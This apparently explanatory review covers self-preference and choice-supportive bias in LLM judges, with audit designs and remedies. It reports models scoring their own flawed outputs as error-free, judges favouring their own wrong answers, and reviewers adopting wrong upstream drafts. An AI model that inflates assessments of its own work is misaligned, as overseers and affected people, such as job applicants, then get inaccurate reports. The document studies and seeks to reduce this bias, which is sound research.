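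This affects how to read an experiment by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*. Three open models translated sentences from Yoruba into English, each producing up to 32 versions, and then scored their own translations to find the best. A score of 0 meant no errors and −25 meant many serious ones. The researchers defined bias as the average amount by which a model's score exceeded an estimate of the true quality:

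| Versions to choose from | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in measured bias to the models favoring their own work when scoring it. The models clearly overrated their translations from the start, but if the study used the same score to select a translation and to measure the bias, the measured bias would rise even for a judge with no self-preference. Whatever the cause, a pipeline that trains a model on the selected outputs would train it partly on the judge's mistakes.

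### Rounds of self-refinement

In the main experiment of *Pride and Prejudice*, six models refined their own work over ten rounds. In each round, the model listed the errors in its current version, wrote a revision and kept it only if its own score for the revision was higher. On translations from four languages into English, bias grew over the rounds for every model. An automatic measure of translation quality showed no improvement for GPT-4 and Gemini, although both scored their later versions higher.

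One of GPT-4's translations shows the pattern. In the source sentence, four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. GPT-4 first wrote that four non-diabetic rats had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored this −11. After two revisions, the translation still said that non-diabetic rats had developed diabetes. The human score was again −11, but GPT-4 now scored it 0, meaning it found no errors.

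A graduate student also rated 50 examples per model from before and after the ten rounds of Yoruba translation. By these ratings, bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. According to another automatic measure, the translations became more fluent and easier to understand but no more accurate.

The rule for keeping revisions may explain part of the rise. A loop that accepts only higher scores will accept some revisions that scored high by luck, so the recorded score can climb while quality stays flat. A paraphrasing test avoids this problem because it doesn't select by score. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each reworded 100 translations from a separate translation system. Quality fell, but all three models overrated the reworded versions more than the originals. This suggests that they prefer their own style, or fluent text in general.

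These results describe models available by early 2024, and newer models may behave differently in such a loop. The largest of three LLaMA2 models already showed less growth in bias than the smaller two. Song's test of repeated reviews suggests that checking again in the same conversation can still go wrong with a recent model, but the test did not track scores over many rounds.

### Benchmarks in which the judge competes

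In the more recent *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for self-preference. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria, such as "the answer contains no commas", instead of an overall score.

They began with criteria that a program could check, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. Their main measure is the ratio

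(share of failed criteria that a judge passes in its own answers) / (the same share in unrelated models' answers)

If a judge marks as passed 30% of the criteria that its own answers failed and 20% of those that other models' answers failed, the ratio is 1.5. On 541 instruction-following prompts, all but one judge had a ratio above 1, but only two had a ratio significantly above 1. On programming problems, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

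GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming tests correctly, so the ratio of 20 is based on errors that were rare overall. The ratio could reflect the misunderstanding that produced the faulty code rather than favouritism. Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't rule out a mistake that only GPT-5 makes, both when writing code and when judging it. A pipeline that relied on GPT-5 to check its own code would let the faulty code through whether the cause was favouritism or misunderstanding.

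The effect on published scores is clearest on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Many of its criteria are subjective, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. However, Gemma 3 4B is a small model that few people would choose to grade a benchmark.

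When GPT-5 is the judge, how much it would gain on a rival in a ranking depends on how it scores that rival. It overrated itself by 4.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.0, so it would gain only 2.6 points on that model. It underrated GPT-oss-120B by 1.5 points, so it would gain 6.1 on that one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.9 points, so part of the 4.6 may reflect a tendency that other strong judges share. These shifts could change the order of two models only if their true scores are close.

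A vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following prompts but did not remove it. This fits the calculation for a mixed panel, in which judges with different favourites dilute each other's bias. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria or scored each answer separately.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, studied a similar case outside model rankings. OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on programming students' answers, and three researchers and an LLM scored it. The LLM gave its own feedback higher scores than the researchers did. The researchers also rated o1's feedback above the assistants' on average, so the bias inflated o1's scores but did not cause its lead.

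### From résumé preferences to shortlists

Hiring is one area where researchers have projected outcomes from a measured preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were widely used. Several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote a new summary for each applicant from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the one it judged stronger.

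After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models' self-preference ranged from 67% to 82%. Self-preference here is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one, so 82% means that it picked its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Models were less consistent in preferring their own summaries to other models'. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own over those by LLaMA 3.3 70B, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own.

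The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. For example, if applicants with human-written résumés had a 20% chance, those who used the employer's model would have a chance of about 25% to 32%. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

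The experiment measured the models' preference for certain summaries, but the effect on shortlists is projected from that preference. The models were given only two summaries of the same person. A real screening tool would also use work experience and education, and differences between applicants could outweigh the style of a summary. The controls for writing quality are also imperfect, so the models may have preferred a model-written summary because it presented the applicant better.

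The experiment tested whether evaluators prefer text they wrote, and no applicant had been chosen or rejected beforehand. Zhuang and colleagues studied applicants after a choice, but they measured how evaluators described neutral traits, not whether a different person would have got the job. A pipeline could combine the two effects. A model might shortlist an applicant partly because it wrote her summary, then describe her more favourably because she is on the shortlist. Neither study tested this combination.

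### Chains of agents

Zhuang and colleagues warn that choice-supportive bias "could theoretically amplify" as one agent passes its decision to the next. Their experiment ends with a single evaluation, so it does not test this.

Whether the bias grows depends on how much of it each agent inherits. Suppose every agent adds b points in favour of the original choice and also keeps a fraction r of the previous agent's leaning. After n agents, the total is

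b(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

The total leaning grows without limit if r is 1 or more, and levels off at b / (1 − r) if r is below 1. With b = 0.43 and r = 0.5, it approaches 0.86. By the earlier formula, the last agent would then detect a wrong choice about 54% of the time, compared with 66% for the first. A chain can therefore make reviews less effective even if each agent discards half of the leaning it inherits.

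Experiments have started to measure what one agent passes on to the next, though not for this bias in particular. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of two models, in which one drafts an answer and the other reviews it with its own evidence. The study tested five reviewing models on five question sets and compared each model's answers with and without the draft. Of the 2,667 items the reviewers answered correctly alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the draft. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and question set. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers checked, the reviewer had adopted the exact wrong answer in the draft.

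A second attempt can also change an answer by chance, so the researchers gave a comparison group the same number of attempts without the draft. On database questions, GPT-4o-mini changed 17 correct answers with the draft and 2 without it. Having the reviewer answer first did not prevent a wrong draft from misleading it. In the latitude experiment, by contrast, Gemma changed its answer to match opposing advice less than half as often when its earlier answer was visible. The drafts contained evidence and reasoning as well as an answer, which may have made them more persuasive.

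In a test similar to moving a choice label, Gong and colleagues changed only the draft's final answer and the sentence stating its conclusion. The reviewers' answers shifted significantly in four of nine combinations, so a stated conclusion can influence a reviewer even when the surrounding reasoning supports something else. Calling the draft "unverified tool output", or giving no source, made no detectable difference. None of these labels credited the draft to the reviewer itself, so the result doesn't conflict with the effects of "your own" and "by you".

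Reviewers were often right to follow the draft. Drafts also corrected answers that reviewers would have got wrong, and when reviewers had their own evidence, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The experiment measures changed answers, which are stronger evidence of an effect on outcomes than a change in tone, but it can't distinguish a bias towards earlier decisions from reasonable trust in drafts that are usually right.

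Longer chains of agents can strengthen an initial leaning. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) had four agents in a row divide probabilities among three people in 70 scenarios, such as who should get priority for an organ transplant. Each agent saw the reasoning of those before it. For all eight models tested, the probabilities became more unequal along the chain, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which for three options is proportional to the highest probability minus the lowest. Giving the agents different professions or functions didn't stop the overall rise, although an agent told to reflect on the earlier reasoning reduced it temporarily for some models.

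More unequal probabilities do not necessarily mean a different or worse decision. If the first agent gives three patients 60%, 20% and 20%, and the last gives them 70%, 20% and 10%, the same patient still gets priority. The scenarios also have no agreed right answer, so the study can show that agents became more one-sided but not that they made more mistakes.

Other influences fade along a chain of agents. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), a shift that one agent picked up from social media comments shrank by 54% over two handoffs when later agents could not see the comments. Researchers could test whether choice-supportive bias also fades by starting a chain with a decision they know is wrong and counting how many agents at each step reverse it, with and without the statement that the option "was chosen".

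## Ways to measure and reduce the bias

A company that uses an LLM evaluator can measure how much an earlier choice affects the evaluator's scores without waiting for research on that model. It keeps the options the same and changes only what the evaluator is told about the choice and where that information appears in the input.

### An audit with three factors

Suppose a company wants to test the model that scores its job applicants. It collects pairs of applications, has the model score both applicants in each pair, and varies three things:

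- which applicant the prompt calls "chosen"
- whether the choice was made "by you" or "by another language model"
- whether the model scores the applicants in a new conversation or in one where an assistant turn already contains the choice

This gives eight versions of the prompt for each pair, which the company runs in random order. If it can't run all eight, it can assign versions to pairs at random. It should also collect scores without labels, to show whether a gap comes from higher scores for the chosen applicant or lower scores for the rejected applicant.

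Each applicant is "chosen" in half of the versions, so averaging over the two positions of the label cancels the model's own preference between them, as in the label-moving formula for neutral traits. That leaves four gaps between chosen and rejected applicants. With invented figures, they might be:

| | "By another language model" | "By you" |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Continued conversation | 0.6 | 1.4 |

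The three effects are then

choice label = (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 1.4) / 4 = 0.8

authorship label = (0.8 + 1.4) / 2 − (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

continued conversation = (0.6 + 1.4) / 2 − (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4

The phrase "by you" widens the gap by 0.4 points in a new conversation and by 0.8 in a continued one, a difference that the averages don't show. A company that always starts a new conversation should use the 0.4-point figure.

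The continued conversation needs an extra check, because if a coin toss decides which choice appears in the assistant's turn, the model will often see a choice it would not have made. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on material from other sources can miss the bias, because it is strongest when a model rates what it has just produced. The company should therefore also let the model make a real choice and then score both applicants. To remove the model's prior preference, the company can take the score gap between the chosen and rejected applicants and subtract the gap between the same applicants' unlabelled scores.

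Because the labels are random, any effect they have on the scores is an error in the test, even if a real choice would be useful evidence in ordinary use.

### How many ratings the audit needs

For a comparison of two labels with separate ratings for each, the number needed per label is about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the shift to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists. Chae and colleagues found a shift of 0.43 points between their two authorship labels. If σ is 1.5, then

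n = 2 × 1.5² × 2.8² / 0.43² ≈ 191

The company would need about 190 ratings per label, or 380 in total. A shift half as large would require four times as many.

These ratings must be independent, but repeated ratings of the same applicant are correlated. If each applicant gets m ratings and the correlation between them is ρ, n ratings in total give as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With three ratings per applicant and a correlation of 0.8, 190 ratings are equivalent to about 73 independent ones.

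Pairing turns this correlation into an advantage. Suppose the model gives a strong applicant 6.5 under one label and 6 under the other, and a weak applicant 2.5 and 2. The scores vary widely, but the label shifts both by exactly 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes the differences between applicants, so the number of applicants needed falls to about

191 × (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the company needs about 38 applicants, each rated once under each label, or 76 ratings instead of 380. It can estimate the correlation from a small pilot.

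Testing whether "by you" widens the gap between chosen and rejected applicants takes more data, because it compares two gaps, each of which is the difference between two scores. Without pairing, detecting a change of 0.43 in the gap would take about 380 ratings in each of four conditions, or roughly 1,530 in total. The result would apply only to the model and prompt tested, so the company should repeat the audit when it changes either.

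### Removing labels and starting again

Researchers have tested some remedies directly and only recommended others:

| Remedy | Against the effect of a choice | Against favouring its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding labels | Not tested as a remedy | Blind scores exist for comparison |
| New conversation | Not tested separately | Tested, with mixed results |
| Impersonal wording | Tested, with a partial effect | Little effect on ratings of code |
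| Larger model | Recommended, with conflicting evidence | Larger judges are often worse |
| Disguised authorship | Does not apply | Tested, with a modest effect |
| Debiasing prompts | Tested on four models | Not tested on authorship labels |
| Fine-tuning on balanced examples | Tested on four models | Not tested on authorship labels |

Withholding the labels is the most direct remedy, since an evaluator can't respond to a label it never reads. Chae and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether this works reliably across settings. A pipeline can reveal the choice in other ways, such as through a file called "shortlist", the decision agent's reasons, or a list that always puts the winner first. Withholding the labels also doesn't remove the model's own preferences.

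Starting a new conversation removes the earlier turn as well as the label. This helped models tell good patches from bad ones, but the evidence from Song's reviews of documents and code is weaker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which re-examines those reviews, reports that the new conversation ranked first among four ways of using the same model in only one of the runs. It also notes that the reviewer in the new conversation saw neither the earlier discussion nor the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

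A reviewer who hasn't seen the request may miss a failure to follow it. A fairer test would give the new reviewer the request and the scoring criteria, but not the earlier choice or the reasons for it. This is probably also the best setup for a working pipeline. Simply asking for another review is not a good substitute. In a related experiment by Song, a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%.

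Zhuang and colleagues recommend impersonal wording, which is easy to adopt. In their test, the gap was about a third smaller without the words "by you". Some of the remaining gap may come from the evaluator's own preferences, which rewording cannot remove.

They also recommend using larger models within the same family. Larger models generally did better in the recall test, though perhaps only because they retrieve more features correctly. In the later neutral-trait test, however, GPT-4o had a wider gap than GPT-4o-mini. A company that upgrades its evaluator should therefore measure the bias again rather than assume it has fallen.

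### Disguising who wrote an answer

A judge may recognise its own writing even without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this by changing a few words. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their answers. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's in both orders, and the researchers kept only the verdicts that did not change.

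They were most interested in cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. In these cases, judges that identified an answer as their own were also more likely to prefer it (r = 0.63). The researchers had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and all the judges then preferred their own wrong answers less often. They give exact figures for four additional judges:

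| Judge | Chose the correct answer over its own: before | After | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 0.0% |

The last column also counts cases where the judge's own answer was right, which matters because making a judge favor its own answers less can lower its accuracy in those cases. Mistral Small improved by nearly 7 points on its wrong answers but became slightly less accurate overall, so it must have rejected more of its right answers too. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges in the study. The largest fall was 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.

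Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had worked by making the answers worse. They showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and these judges' preferences changed much less. Thirty people also compared 500 answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality. It is therefore plausible that the synonyms helped by making it harder for judges to recognize their own answers, though three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

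A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own style, it became better at identifying its original answer and preferred its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. If so, no disguise can fully solve the problem, because the judge would still rely on its own judgment of which answer is right.

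They had more success with code. After a separate model rewrote the judges' wrong programs in a different style without changing what they did, two Llama judges chose the correct program at least as often as before against each of six rivals. Some of these results come from very few programs. For example, a rise from 66.67% to 83.33% could mean that a judge went from four correct verdicts out of six to five.

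Mahbub and Feng also recommend taking a majority vote among several judges and not using a model to judge its own answers. Neither these measures nor a disguise would stop an evaluator from reading that "Candidate A was chosen".

### Training on both sides of a choice

Reasoning Dependency Generation (RDG) does target the choice label. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* proposes fine-tuning a model on two kinds of example:

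- 2,000 examples in which the model assesses the same feature as part of a chosen option and as part of a rejected one
- 500 examples in which it must choose between options using only the stated facts, or say which option a fact belongs to

In the first set, for instance, the model might be asked what a preference for writing suggests about an applicant who got the job, then about one who didn't. The prompts include an instruction not to let the outcome influence the assessment. The model being trained writes its own answers to the assessment questions, so the training may partly teach it to follow this instruction even when it isn't in the prompt.

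Training nearly closed the gap in Tendency Scores for all four models:

| Model | Before: chosen / rejected | After: chosen / rejected | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 / −2.54 | 0.13 / −0.10 | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.30 / −3.00 | 0.08 / −0.12 | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 / −0.23 | 0.02 / −0.02 | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07 / −3.30 | 0.11 / −0.17 | 94.8% |

The bias fell by 94.3% on average. On the recall test, where bias is the average of the absolute gaps for good and bad features, the average reduction was 81.5%.

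The study reports that the remaining Tendency Score gap was significant only for DeepSeek-R1. This is doubtful, because GPT-4o's remaining gap of 0.20 is about 2.6 standard errors, based on the published standard errors and assuming the two scores are independent, which would normally be significant. Either way, the remaining gaps are very small on a scale from −5 to +5.

The researchers also trained models on each set of examples alone and compared RDG with four prompting methods. The table shows the average reduction in bias across the four models. A negative number means the bias grew.

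| Method | Neutral traits | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of examples | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Only the 2,000 chosen/rejected examples | 88.2% | −20.5% |
| Only the 500 fact-based examples | 38.8% | 54.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.2% | −104.7% |
| Self-debiasing | 55.4% | −68.7% |
| Explicit prompting | 64.9% | 29.9% |
| Counterfactual prompting | 74.0% | −441.3% |

Each set of examples worked better on the test it resembles. The chosen/rejected examples almost closed the gap for neutral traits but widened the recall gap, while the fact-based examples helped more with recall. The sets also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their content. A control group trained on 2,500 unrelated examples would show how much fine-tuning alone contributes.

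### Can a prompt do the same job?

On the neutral-trait test, prompting worked as well as training with RDG for some models. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-R1's gap from 5.37 to 0.01, compared with 0.28 after RDG. The same prompt cut GPT-4o's gap only to 1.43, compared with 0.20 after RDG.

Prompts can also overcorrect. With self-debiasing, which relies on a model's ability to detect its own bias, DeepSeek-R1 gave rejected options an average of 1.76 and chosen ones −0.46. The explicit method, apparently a direct instruction to avoid bias, made Qwen3-235B favour rejected options by about half a point, though its gap was small to begin with. A company could therefore easily make a fairly neutral evaluator worse by adding such an instruction without testing it.

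The large negative figures for recall can be misleading when the starting bias is low. Step-by-step reasoning increased Qwen3-235B's recall bias by 511%, but the percentage is so high because the average gap started at only 0.036. The gap rose to 0.220, which is still a substantial increase, mainly because accuracy fell on the features of rejected options.

Counterfactual prompting, in which a model considers how its answer would change under different circumstances, raised DeepSeek-R1's recall bias by 907%. The model's accuracy gap between chosen and rejected options became 0.488 for good features and 0.499 for bad ones. Since the two gaps are almost equal, the model had started to attribute both good and bad features to the chosen option, so the 907% increase does not mean that it favoured its choices more. A pipeline that relies on accurate recall should still avoid this prompt.

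Of the four methods, only explicit prompting didn't increase any model's recall bias. It is a reasonable first choice for a company that can't fine-tune its evaluator, as long as the company checks for overcorrection. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) studies similar prompts, which warn a judge about a bias or have it criticise its first verdict. The paper covers seven biases, including a preference for the first answer and for whatever the majority supports, but not the effects of choice or authorship labels.

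### How far to trust the training results

Four of the researchers behind RDG also helped develop the tests used to evaluate it. This is a normal way to follow up a finding, but it makes independent replication more important. Any bias in GPT-4o's scoring would also affect the neutral-trait results before and after training.

A bigger concern is that the training closely resembles the test. A sample training prompt contains the features of two options, the selection that was made and a request for an objective assessment of certain features. This is close to the task in the neutral-trait test. The researchers took the test features from other sources to avoid reusing training content, but a model could still learn how to answer this kind of question without becoming fairer in other tasks.

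A model might also learn to write bland descriptions. If it writes that every applicant's preference for writing "may or may not suit the role", its Tendency Scores will be close to zero and the gap will disappear. But the description would be useless to a company that needs someone to write instructions for remote staff. The test can't distinguish such descriptions from careful assessments that ignore the choice.

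In the recall results, a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that training improved the model. GPT-4o-mini's gap for good features went from 0.321 to −0.068, but its average accuracy across good and bad features was 51% before training and 48% after it. Its errors only became more even. DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy fell from 85% to 50%, much as Qwen3-235B's did.

Such a fall is hard to explain, because performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by only about one percentage point for each model. The training may have damaged this particular skill, or the study may have calculated some of the recall figures differently from others. Either way, the published numbers do not support the study's claim that RDG preserved factual accuracy. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, improved slightly, but BBQ doesn't measure whether a model can match facts to options.

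The three-factor audit would be a stronger test of RDG. Researchers could have a model score applicants or code patches before and after training, in a format not used in the training examples. They should include some pairs in which one option is clearly better, and sometimes label the worse one "chosen". If training makes the model a better evaluator, the labels should affect its scores less and it should recognise the better option more often.
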